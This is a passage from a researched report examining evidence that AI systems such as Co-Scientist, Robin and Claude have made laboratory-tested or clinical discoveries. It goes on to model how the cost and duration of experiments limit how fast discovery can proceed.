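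Researchers can estimate how many accepted candidates are right by testing only a random sample of them. If the 34 compounds in the 2026 test had been such a sample, the eight that formed would imply a success rate between about 12% and 40%. Testing more compounds would narrow that range.

Finding out how many correct candidates the proxy rejects takes far more tests, because correct ones are rare among the rejects. If 1 reject in 100,000 is correct, researchers would have to test about 100,000 to find one. They can test the proxy on known materials instead, but the new candidates may not resemble them.

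Researchers who can recheck only some results can make better use of those checks by choosing which results to recheck. Aduru estimated what would happen if a laboratory could repeat the compute-intensive calculation for only a fifth of GNoME's materials. A random fifth would contain about 20% of the materials whose verdict, stable or unstable, would change. Choosing the materials closest to the boundary between stable and unstable would find 40.4% of them, and also taking their chemistry into account would find 45.8%.

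Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest better filters for choosing which compounds to make. Eleven of their 34 compounds had a low predicted risk of disorder, were stable according to one of the databases and passed a simulation of how their atoms vibrate. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the group identified these filters using the same 34 results, so the 73% success rate probably overstates how well they would work on other compounds. A fair test would need new compounds. Chemists could run that test fairly soon because arc melting is quick and cheap, whereas testing a filter for medicines that help patients would take clinical trials.

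## AI findings that were tested in the laboratory or the clinic

Several AI systems have proposed treatments or biological mechanisms that researchers then tested in cells, bacteria or patients. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that AI makes discoveries only where answers are easy to check. To judge each case, we need to know how many candidates researchers tested, who chose them, and whether candidates from another source did worse in the same test.

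### Google's Co-Scientist

Google built Co-Scientist on its Gemini 2.0 model to help scientists form hypotheses. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some of the system's agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a language model compares them in pairs to select which to develop. Until a laboratory tests a hypothesis, only a language model has checked it. According to Nature Asia, *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin on 19 May 2026.

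The test on liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, was the most informative because a human scientist also proposed candidates. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, might contribute to the disease. It suggested drugs that block three kinds of protein. For comparison, one of the researchers chose two other proteins from the literature.

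| Protein to block | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Drugs that reduced scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | 1 | 1 |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | 3 |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | 0 |
| EZH2 | Scientist | 1 | 0 |
| SMARCA2/4 | Scientist | 1 | 0 |

The group tested the drugs on organoids, which are tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. On day 13 of growth, they added a drug together with a protein that triggers scarring. They tracked the scarring until day 25 by measuring the glow from labelled collagen-producing cells. Some control organoids received neither the drug nor the protein, and others received only the protein. The group also tested three types of drug already known to reduce scarring, to confirm that the test could detect a real effect.

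Blocking worked for two of the three proteins that Co-Scientist suggested and for neither of the two that a scientist suggested. If the five proteins had been split at random, both of the effective targets would have landed in the group of three 30% of the time. The comparison also involved only one scientist, who was an author of the paper, along with several Google researchers.

Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the successful drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. Co-Scientist may therefore have recalled and combined the existing literature well rather than found something new. That would still be useful to a laboratory that can test only a few drugs.

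The liver researchers also narrowed the search before Co-Scientist began, by choosing the disease, the focus on epigenomic changes and the organoids. They told PsyPost that they used a single prompt (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*), whereas Google Research says that experts guided all of Co-Scientist's laboratory tests. Both can be true, because the researchers' earlier choices also guided the work.

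In a second test, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists reviewed its suggestions and selected five to test, and three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. KIRA6, one of three further drugs with weaker earlier links to the disease, also slowed their growth. These results come from cell lines, and the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to Nature Asia. Many drugs stop cancer cells growing in a dish, so the success rate means little without a comparison with drugs chosen another way.

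The third test compared Co-Scientist's answer with an unpublished finding. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA travels in a shell that attaches to tails taken from different viruses. Co-Scientist reached the same explanation within two days and ranked it first among its hypotheses.

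Co-Scientist correctly answered a question whose experimental result it had not seen. However, the group had reported in a 2023 paper that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and *New Scientist* found that Co-Scientist had received that paper. Co-Scientist still had to suggest that the tails came from viruses of different species, which was a good inference but a much smaller one than the years of laboratory work might suggest.

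### Robin and a drug for eye disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, developed Robin. People still carry out Robin's experiments, but unlike Co-Scientist, Robin also analyses the results and uses them to propose the next candidates. In a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine describes the two systems as a move towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step".

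Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used an AI system, Robin, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked these proposals, and the top one was to test how well cells at the back of the eye swallow waste. Robin then read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might help the cells do this, and ranked them.

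The researchers tested the top five candidate drugs on a line of human retinal cells. They grew the cells for more than a week, added the drug, and an hour later added beads that glow after a cell swallows them. They measured the glow three hours after that. Control cells received only the solvent used to dissolve the drugs. Robin had suggested using pieces of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they had them available.

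One of the five drugs, Y-27632, helped the cells swallow more beads. Robin had found it in a paper that already reported this effect in retinal cells. Given the results, Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which acts on the same protein as Y-27632 and was a sensible choice because it is already approved in Japan to treat glaucoma.

Ripasudil increased swallowing in both analyses of the data, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Robin calculated a 7.5-fold increase, while a human analyst calculated a 1.75-fold increase from the same data. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues say this was minimal, so it does not explain the difference.

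The researchers also compared the language model's rankings with those of experts. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten drugs were in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance. When shown the same pair of drugs again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. These figures measure only agreement and consistency, and a drug that experts rank highly may still fail.

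The published paper made more cautious claims than the preprint. The 2025 preprint announced "a novel treatment", while the *Nature* abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) refers to promising candidates. The evidence had also grown by then. Ghareeb's *Robin* (2026) reports that the team confirmed findings in retinal cells taken directly from people, and Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful drug, KL001.

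FutureHouse says the original project took about two and a half months from the idea to the first paper. The project measured how well cells swallowed beads, as a proxy for preserving sight. Testing whether ripasudil actually preserves sight would take much longer, because dry macular degeneration usually develops over years.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

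The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples and told them to search databases containing billions of gene sequences. The scientists did not publish their exact prompts.

According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions worked for 21.5 hours and processed about 216 million tokens. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* gives the stages of the search:

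1. The agents collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases.
2. They picked out about 3,500 candidate systems.
3. They narrowed these to about 20 for closer study.
4. While reading the DNA near one enzyme's gene, an agent noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals.

The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and the repeated DNA. Researchers had already described the enzyme and part of the nearby DNA in 2021, as Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and connect all three parts.

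People then tested whether bacteria make RNA from the repeats. They first looked at data from another group's 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA present while a virus infected bacteria. They also put the repeats into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. In both cases they found small RNA molecules from the repeated region. They have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these molecules.

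The repeats are the best-established part of the discovery so far, because anyone with the published DNA can quickly confirm them. Finding out what ART does will take much more laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that ART may be a new gene-editing mechanism, though he called the finding preliminary. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said that the results do not demonstrate gene editing.

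#### The Copenhagen group's earlier work

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings. He told Zimmer they had found the RNA and the neighbouring protein more than a year earlier. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he also said they had analysed the same data from 2022.

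Mestre had used Claude for the previous three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on any user transcripts and says its biology team cannot access them. It also says it knew of no published work describing ART.

If Mestre's account of his research is correct, Claude was not the first to find the system, though its finding may have been the first made public. The earlier work would also support Anthropic's result, because two groups would have identified the same three parts, but it would not show whether Claude found them independently.

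Another experiment in Anthropic's preprint makes an independent discovery more plausible. Anthropic gave seven models the relevant DNA and asked them to describe the system. The four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. One model's rate fell to 32% when the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools. It often missed the repeats because it never read a stretch long enough to include two of them.

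Recognising the repeats is therefore fairly easy for a capable model that looks in the right place. However, the models may have learned about ART during training. A better test would use a capable model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. The model would also have to start from the full database, since choosing where to look was a large part of the work.

Infobae reports that a team including Stanford researchers published a paper the same week describing similar repeats beside another family of enzymes. The team used a model trained only on DNA. This suggests that AI is good at finding unusual patterns in the large amount of DNA that nobody has examined closely.

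### Models that direct automated laboratories

Machines were choosing and running biological experiments long before language models existed. *The more you automate, the less you see* cites Ross King's "Robot Scientist", which investigated the functions of yeast genes. The robot hypothesized which gene controls which chemical step, chose an experiment to distinguish between the hypotheses, and used the result to choose the next experiment.

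In a 2004 paper in *Nature*, King and colleagues compared different ways of choosing these experiments. The system's method did about as well as people. It cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. This is good evidence that the system could judge which experiments would be useful before running them, because all the methods were tested on the same problem. But people had written a detailed model of the yeast's chemistry in advance, so the system only had to choose among hypotheses that could be stated in terms of that model.

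Language models can work from an incomplete description of an experiment. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes Coscientist, a chemistry system that combines literature searches, planning and code, and is unrelated to Google's AI co-scientist. In 2023, its developers at Carnegie Mellon University used it with GPT-4 to plan two well-known kinds of chemical reaction and control the equipment that mixed the ingredients. Coscientist made the intended products, but a person moved the plates between instruments.

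OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The method, called cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, they reached a cost per gram 40% below the lowest previously published.

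People set the goal, prepared the ingredients and loaded the equipment, while GPT-5 chose the mixtures. The result is for one easily measured protein, so the best recipe may not work as well for other proteins. The companies that supplied the model and the laboratory reported the result themselves.

The experiment resembles AlphaEvolve's searches more than a typical drug project, because the robots could test many mixtures at once and each test gave a numerical score. Its success shows that in some parts of biology, engineers can build a physical checker with most of the advantages of a computer program, so it is not evidence against the limit explanation.

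### Drugs that have reached patients

The arthritis drug baricitinib has the strongest clinical evidence of any treatment described here that researchers found with help from AI. In early 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, using a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases. Machine learning had extracted many of these links from scientific papers.

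Richardson and colleagues searched a database for drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. In February 2020, they reported in *The Lancet* that the database contained 378 such compounds. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked AAK1 strongly. The researchers proposed baricitinib because an ordinary dose should be enough to block the protein and because the drug also reduces inflammation.

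The proposal came before any trial of baricitinib for Covid-19, so it was a real prediction. The largest test was the British RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned 8,156 hospital patients to usual care with or without the drug. Within 28 days, 12% of those given baricitinib had died, compared with 14% of the others. Two other large trials also found some benefit, although one missed its primary endpoint. The US regulator approved the drug for hospital patients with Covid-19 in May 2022.

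The drug worked, but perhaps not for the predicted reason. Doctors soon found that other anti-inflammatory treatments also helped, so the effect on AAK1 may have mattered little. Experts at BenevolentAI directed the search and interpreted its results. In 2023, the company's own eczema drug, BEN-2293, did no better than a placebo at relieving symptoms.

#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of AI drug design because AI helped choose its target protein and design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says that it went from looking for a target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months, and that its chemists made fewer than 80 molecules.

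In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. It also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. On average, this rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo.

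The difference is about 119 millilitres, but the groups were small. Given the published uncertainty ranges, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The highest dose also had the best result of three groups, and selecting the best of several uncertain results tends to overstate the effect. The trial gives a good reason to run a larger one but does not establish that rentosertib slows the disease.

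#### Zasocitinib and Isomorphic Labs

Zasocitinib is a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics designed with Schrödinger, using physical simulations and machine learning. Nimbus sold it to the drug company Takeda. In a trial published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2024, patients took one of four doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Psoriasis improved by at least 75% in about two-thirds of patients on each of the two highest doses, compared with 6% on placebo.

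In December 2025 Takeda reported, in a company announcement and not a published paper, that the drug had also succeeded in two larger, final-stage trials. It is unclear how much credit AI deserves for the drug, because its discovery also relied heavily on physical simulation and researchers already knew that blocking the same protein could treat psoriasis.

Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, is at an earlier stage. In January 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. A year later, he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. In February 2026 the company published a technical report on its drug-design system, with scores for predicting how molecules bind to proteins. These scores are useful proxies, but they don't show that a drug works in people.

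#### How often AI-designed drugs succeed

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) compared the results for drugs from AI-focused companies with historical averages. Of 24 drugs that had completed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, a rate well above the historical average. In the second phase, which usually gives the first good evidence of whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, about the same as the historical average.

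The first result could mean that AI helps companies design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, properties they can partly predict from past data. The figures show no clear advantage in choosing a mechanism that will treat the disease. But with four successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could be much better or much worse than older methods. Companies may also have chosen easier diseases or better-known proteins for their first drugs.

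### Good judgement or fast screening

In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on laboratory tests of about 2,300 compounds, then had it rank about 6,000 others by how likely they were to stop *E. coli* growing. They checked the ranking directly by testing compounds from both ends of it. Of the 99 top-ranked compounds they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria growing, compared with two of the 63 ranked lowest. One of the 51, halicin, also treated infections in mice.

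This network had learned something useful about which compounds to test, but it needed thousands of quick tests of the same kind to learn from. Running that many is possible with bacteria in a dish and much harder for a disease that develops over years.

The table lists the main cases roughly from the cheapest test to the most expensive, judging by the time and materials each needs.

| Case | Cost of one test | Who chose the candidates | Comparison |
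|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Low: one mixture in a robotic laboratory | Mostly the model | Previous best recipe |
| Halicin | Low: bacteria grown in a dish | A neural network, then people | Low-ranked compounds |
| Robin | Fairly low: about a week of cell growth | Robin ranked them; people tested 15 | Solvent only |
| ART | Moderate: a laboratory experiment on RNA | Agents chose about 20 from over 200,000 | Earlier data on viral infection |
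| Co-Scientist, liver | Moderate: weeks of tissue growth | Co-Scientist chose three proteins | A scientist's two choices |
| Rentosertib | Very high: a 71-patient trial | AI and company scientists | Placebo |
| Baricitinib | Very high: trials with thousands of patients | Experts using an AI-built database | Usual care or placebo |

The Robot Scientist and the antibiotic network provide the best evidence that AI can choose well what to test, because both did better than an alternative under the same conditions. Co-Scientist's results also support this, but they involve few candidates, and much of the relevant knowledge had already been published. Baricitinib was a good choice for an expensive test, but one success does not show how often the same method would work.

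GPT-5's work with Ginkgo was mainly fast screening, in which the model used each round to improve the next. The search that found ART was also a fast screen, of existing data, but noticing the repeats took some judgement. The antibiotic network's work involved both speed and judgement, since it ranked thousands of compounds and the ranking proved useful.

Without results for the drugs that Robin ranked lower, nobody can tell how much its ranking helped. The record for ART is incomplete because Anthropic has not published the exact prompts and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. For zasocitinib, there is no evidence of what the same chemists would have designed without machine learning.

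## How slow and costly tests limit the pace of discovery

Robots tried more than 36,000 protein recipes for GPT-5. Researchers working with Robin tested 15 drugs, and baricitinib needed trials with thousands of patients. A simple calculation shows how a test's cost and length affect the pace of discovery, and where better AI could help.

### A model of tests and rounds

Researchers usually test candidates in rounds. They start a batch together, wait for the results and use them to choose the next batch. Four numbers describe this process:

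- c, the cost of one test
- T, the time that one round takes
- n, the number of tests in a round
- p, the chance that a chosen candidate succeeds

If each candidate succeeds or fails independently and p stays the same, the chance of at least one success in a round is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average time to the first success is

T / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

and the average cost of testing per success is c / p.

The following illustration uses invented numbers for a computer with 20 processors, a laboratory that fills one 96-sample plate at a time, and a series of clinical trials.

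| | Computer | Laboratory | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 20 checks in 100 seconds | 96 samples in two weeks | One treatment in three years |
| Number of tests | 17,280 a day | About 2,500 a year | Three in a decade |
| Number of rounds | 864 a day | 26 a year | Three in a decade |
| Average wait if 1 candidate in 10,000 works | 14 hours | 4 years | 30,000 years |
| Average wait if 1 in 100 works | 9 minutes | 3 weeks | 300 years |

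Nobody would run clinical trials on treatments that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Companies start trials only after a treatment has passed many cheaper tests. If those tests raise the chance of success to 1 in 3, the average wait for a treatment that works falls to nine years.

The model assumes that every test gives a clear answer, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. If the laboratory has to test each candidate three times to be confident of the result, its 2,500 tests cover only about 830 candidates a year.

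### Faster thinking and better choices

Suppose reading, planning and analysis take 30% of a project and experiments take 70%. If AI does the reading, planning and analysis instantly, the experiments still take just as long, so the project runs only 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a more extreme example from biomedical research, in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project. Doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

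AI could also help by choosing better experiments. If a project needs four rounds of tests instead of ten, the experimental part runs 2.5 times faster. If AI also made the thinking instant, the whole project would run about 3.6 times faster.

Even a small improvement in judgement can speed up discovery. In the laboratory example, raising the chance that a chosen candidate works from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 330 cuts the average from ten rounds to four, although more than 99% of the model's choices would still fail.

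But a cheap checker can't provide this improvement. If the laboratory had one, it would already have used it to screen the candidates, and the remaining uncertainty would be about things the checker misses. The model has to rely on past results and its training to pick candidates that are more likely to work. The limit explanation predicts that current AI will do this poorly, while the convenience explanation allows that it could do well.

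*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments set the pace, AI can compare a hypothesis with far more past results than one person could, which should help researchers design the next experiment. However, thinking for longer without new results may bring diminishing returns. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a system that built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 steps. After a few hundred, its new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between them.

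DeBardeleben also cites a benchmark for ranking hypotheses. Scores based on a model's confidence ranked them better than a model acting as judge did, but were still far from reliable. The benchmark used published hypotheses, so it may not show how well models rank ideas that nobody has investigated.

People also have to choose between explanations without a decisive test. Dwarkesh, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, argues that scientists rely on judgement they cannot yet put into words, let alone turn into a training reward. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the orbit. A model that had learned to propose a hidden planet would have been right about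 Uranus and wrong about Mercury. The example is weak evidence that human judgement is superior, since the astronomers made the same mistake.

The cost of a test also affects which idea is best. In July 2026 Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. She and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting the system's misunderstanding of the question. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a *Nature* report, says the system then produced 108 strategies overnight and rejected all but one. That one reversed her laboratory's usual approach, and the colleague said they had never thought of anything like it.

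Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request, adding the deadlines and budget of a doctorate as constraints, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. The original strategy may still be right, but she would need a larger project to test it.

### What scientists say is slowing them down

In September 2026, researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published the broadest data so far on how AI is changing scientific work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

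That saving comes mostly from faster thinking. A scientist who finished a 45-hour week's work in seven fewer hours would be working about 1.18 times as fast. The survey also included a question about what was slowing research down.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| The main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments, in the past two years | 44% |
| The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown | 41% |
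| Physical experiments and data collection were the main constraint | 24% |
| More than a tenth of the time saved went on checking AI output | 89% of those who saved time |
| More than a quarter of the time saved went on checking AI output | 46% of those who saved time |

The 24% figure comes from DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), which says experiments were the most common answer, rising to 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. About three-quarters of the scientists named something else as their main constraint.

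Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Those users are probably more likely to have seen their bottlenecks move, so the shares could be lower among scientists in general. The survey also relied on the scientists' own impressions and had no comparison group that did not use AI.

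A growing backlog of untested ideas does not by itself show whether AI is speeding up discovery. DeepTech gives the example of a group that used to propose ten ideas a month and test eight. With AI it proposes 100 and tests ten. If one idea in ten is right, the group used to find an average of 0.8 right ideas a month. It now finds an average of one if it picks its ten tests at random and ten if it picks perfectly, with 90 ideas left untested either way.

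The study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, so it can't show which case is closer to reality. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many of them seem worth considering. Testing a random sample from the backlog would show whether scientists are leaving good ideas untested.

The survey also provides some support for the convenience explanation. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. According to DeepTech, these safer projects tend to have plenty of data, clear standards and answers that are fairly easy to check. Choosing them would concentrate discoveries in checkable areas even if AI were equally capable elsewhere. But scientists may be choosing them because AI is less useful elsewhere, so the survey doesn't show which explanation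 is right.

#### DeepMind's essay on validation

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, published in July 2026, argues that ideas are becoming easy to produce while refuting wrong ones remains slow and expensive. Based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, it concludes that the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields, and that even in mathematics people struggle to absorb AI-generated proofs.

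The essay explains the problem well, but it relies on examples and expert opinion. The September survey's numbers fit the essay's argument, but the two sources are not independent. The essay thanks Juan Mateos-Garcia and Catherine Pollard for their help, and both also co-wrote the survey study. Google also sells AI agents to scientists, and the essay recommends that governments fund access to agents as well as laboratories and shared data.

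### Getting more from slow tests

#### Automated laboratories

Automation can make rounds shorter and larger. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for the DREAM Cloud Lab, where researchers will request a protein remotely, AI will design it, and machines will make and test it. According to DeepTech, the laboratory plans to make and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years. That is about 75,000 a year, or 30 times as many as the laboratory in the illustration tests. Each protein would cost about $67 if the grant covers everything. These are still plans, and the proteins will all go through similar steps.

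James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. The equipment can also be prohibitively expensive. DeBardeleben expects automation to help most where samples, instruments and procedures are standard, and less in fields that depend on unique observations or large facilities.

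The San Francisco company Capable says that it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. Much of the speed came from on-site mouse facilities, pre-approved procedures and veterinarians on standby. Daily rounds of testing would give Capable 14 times as many chances to learn as a laboratory with two-week rounds. But a drug that affects mice within a day may still fail in people.

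#### Parallel experiments

Laboratories with more money can run more tests at once. If each batch takes two weeks and 1 candidate in 10,000 works, doubling the batch from 96 to 192 cuts the average wait from four years to two. If 1 in 100 works, the wait falls only from 3.2 weeks to 2.3, because most batches of 96 already contain a success.

The RECOVERY trial, which later tested baricitinib, is a good example of parallel testing in medicine. It compared several Covid-19 treatments with usual care at the same time, and about three months after enrolling its first patients it found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. The result came quickly because hospitals had many patients to enrol and the trial measured deaths within 28 days. Enrolling more patients would not have sped up a trial that measured their health after five years.

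Rounds of testing cannot run in parallel when each round depends on the results of the one before. For example, chemists cannot redesign a drug to avoid a side effect until they know what the side effect is.

#### Choosing the most informative test

*Scaling Science* (2026) argues that AI systems must decide which evidence is worth obtaining and how much to spend on it. Good experimental design can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them individually takes up to 1,000 tests, or 11 plates.

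Chemists could instead number the compounds from 0 to 999 and write each number in binary, using ten digits. They would then make ten mixtures, one for each digit position, and add a compound to a mixture if its number has a 1 in that position. The successful compound's number has a 1 in each position where the mixture kills the bacterium and a 0 everywhere else. This takes ten tests, all run in one round, instead of 1,000. The method fails if the compounds interfere with one another, become too weak when mixed, or include more than one that works, so chemists need to know the compounds well enough to judge whether it will work.

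King's Robot Scientist showed that a machine can choose informative experiments too, but it relied on a detailed model of yeast chemistry, and many fields have no comparable model.

DeBardeleben warns that experiments that are each sensible can still all rest on the same mistake. He recommends that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. This would lower the success rate in the short term but could prevent years of work on a wrong idea.

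A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests checking an AI's ranking by including two or three of its lower-ranked candidates in every screen. If the true success rates were 20% for the top candidates and 5% for the others, researchers would need to test about 75 of each kind to detect the difference reliably. With three lower-ranked candidates per screen, that would take 25 screens.

#### Shared data

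One experiment can answer several questions if researchers publish the data in a usable form. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes OpenAI's account of a project in which thousands of AI agents studied an existing atlas of how disrupting individual genes affects different cell types in the mouse brain. OpenAI estimated that people would have needed months to a year to do a comparable analysis. The agents reproduced findings from earlier human analyses and proposed new leads, which researchers still need to test in experiments.

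Shared data can reduce the number of new experiments, especially if laboratories also publish their failures. DeBardeleben stresses that laboratories must record the conditions and uncertainty of a negative result. If a laboratory reports only that a reaction failed, the next group cannot tell whether the idea was wrong or the oven was too cold. Google DeepMind recommends paying to maintain public datasets and create new ones. AlphaFold is the best evidence that this can work, although it relied on decades of measurements.

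### Delays that better choices cannot remove

Blekhman lists many causes of delay in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and researchers also need approval for work with people, animals or dangerous microbes. Institutions could shorten these delays without new technology. Experiments on mice are harder to speed up, because breeding a colony with the right genes takes many months, and some give useful results only after the animals have grown old.

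Researchers cannot speed up a test that measures a long-term outcome. To learn whether a treatment prevents deaths over ten years, they must either follow patients for ten years or rely on an earlier sign, such as a change in blood pressure, which may predict deaths poorly. They can sometimes use old records instead, but those cannot show the effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

Detecting rare harms requires many patients as well as time. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. A better model can help researchers decide which harms to look for, but the trial still needs enough patients to detect those harms.

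### Forecasts from optimists and sceptics

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, a speedup of about ten times. If experiments take 70% of a typical project's time and AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the experimental part would have to run seven times faster to reach that speedup. Cutting the number of rounds from ten to four would make it 2.5 times faster. Each round would also have to be 2.8 times faster, taking five days instead of two weeks, for example.

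That is conceivable in chemistry or cell biology, but hardly for a three-year trial in patients. However, Amodei's forecast is about biology as a whole, so running more projects at once could also contribute. He made the forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he accepted that experiments take time. He expected much of the gain to come from a few discoveries of new tools and methods, which can speed up many later projects.

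Noahpinion expects a golden age of science because companies can create as many AI researchers as their computers will run, and these researchers can read the whole literature and develop theories quickly. He accepts that some essential task may still need people. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects robots to run laboratories day and night and succeed through trial and error on a huge scale. His forecast could come true even if AI never becomes good at choosing experiments, since cheaper tests would make up for poor choices.

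Blekhman is less hopeful about the next few years. He compares AI with office computers, which took more than a decade to measurably raise productivity because companies first had to reorganise their work. Like the optimists, he believes that AI will eventually transform science. He disagrees with them mainly about how soon this will happen and how much institutions must change first.

Good measurements of AI's effect on laboratories would help settle this, but few exist. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported such measurements, but MIT later announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The paper is therefore not evidence for either side.

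### Predictions for each field

Both explanations predict faster progress where tests are quick. They differ on what AI will achieve when a machine cannot check its answers, or when researchers can run only a few tests.

| Field and usual test | If the limit explanation is right | If the convenience explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
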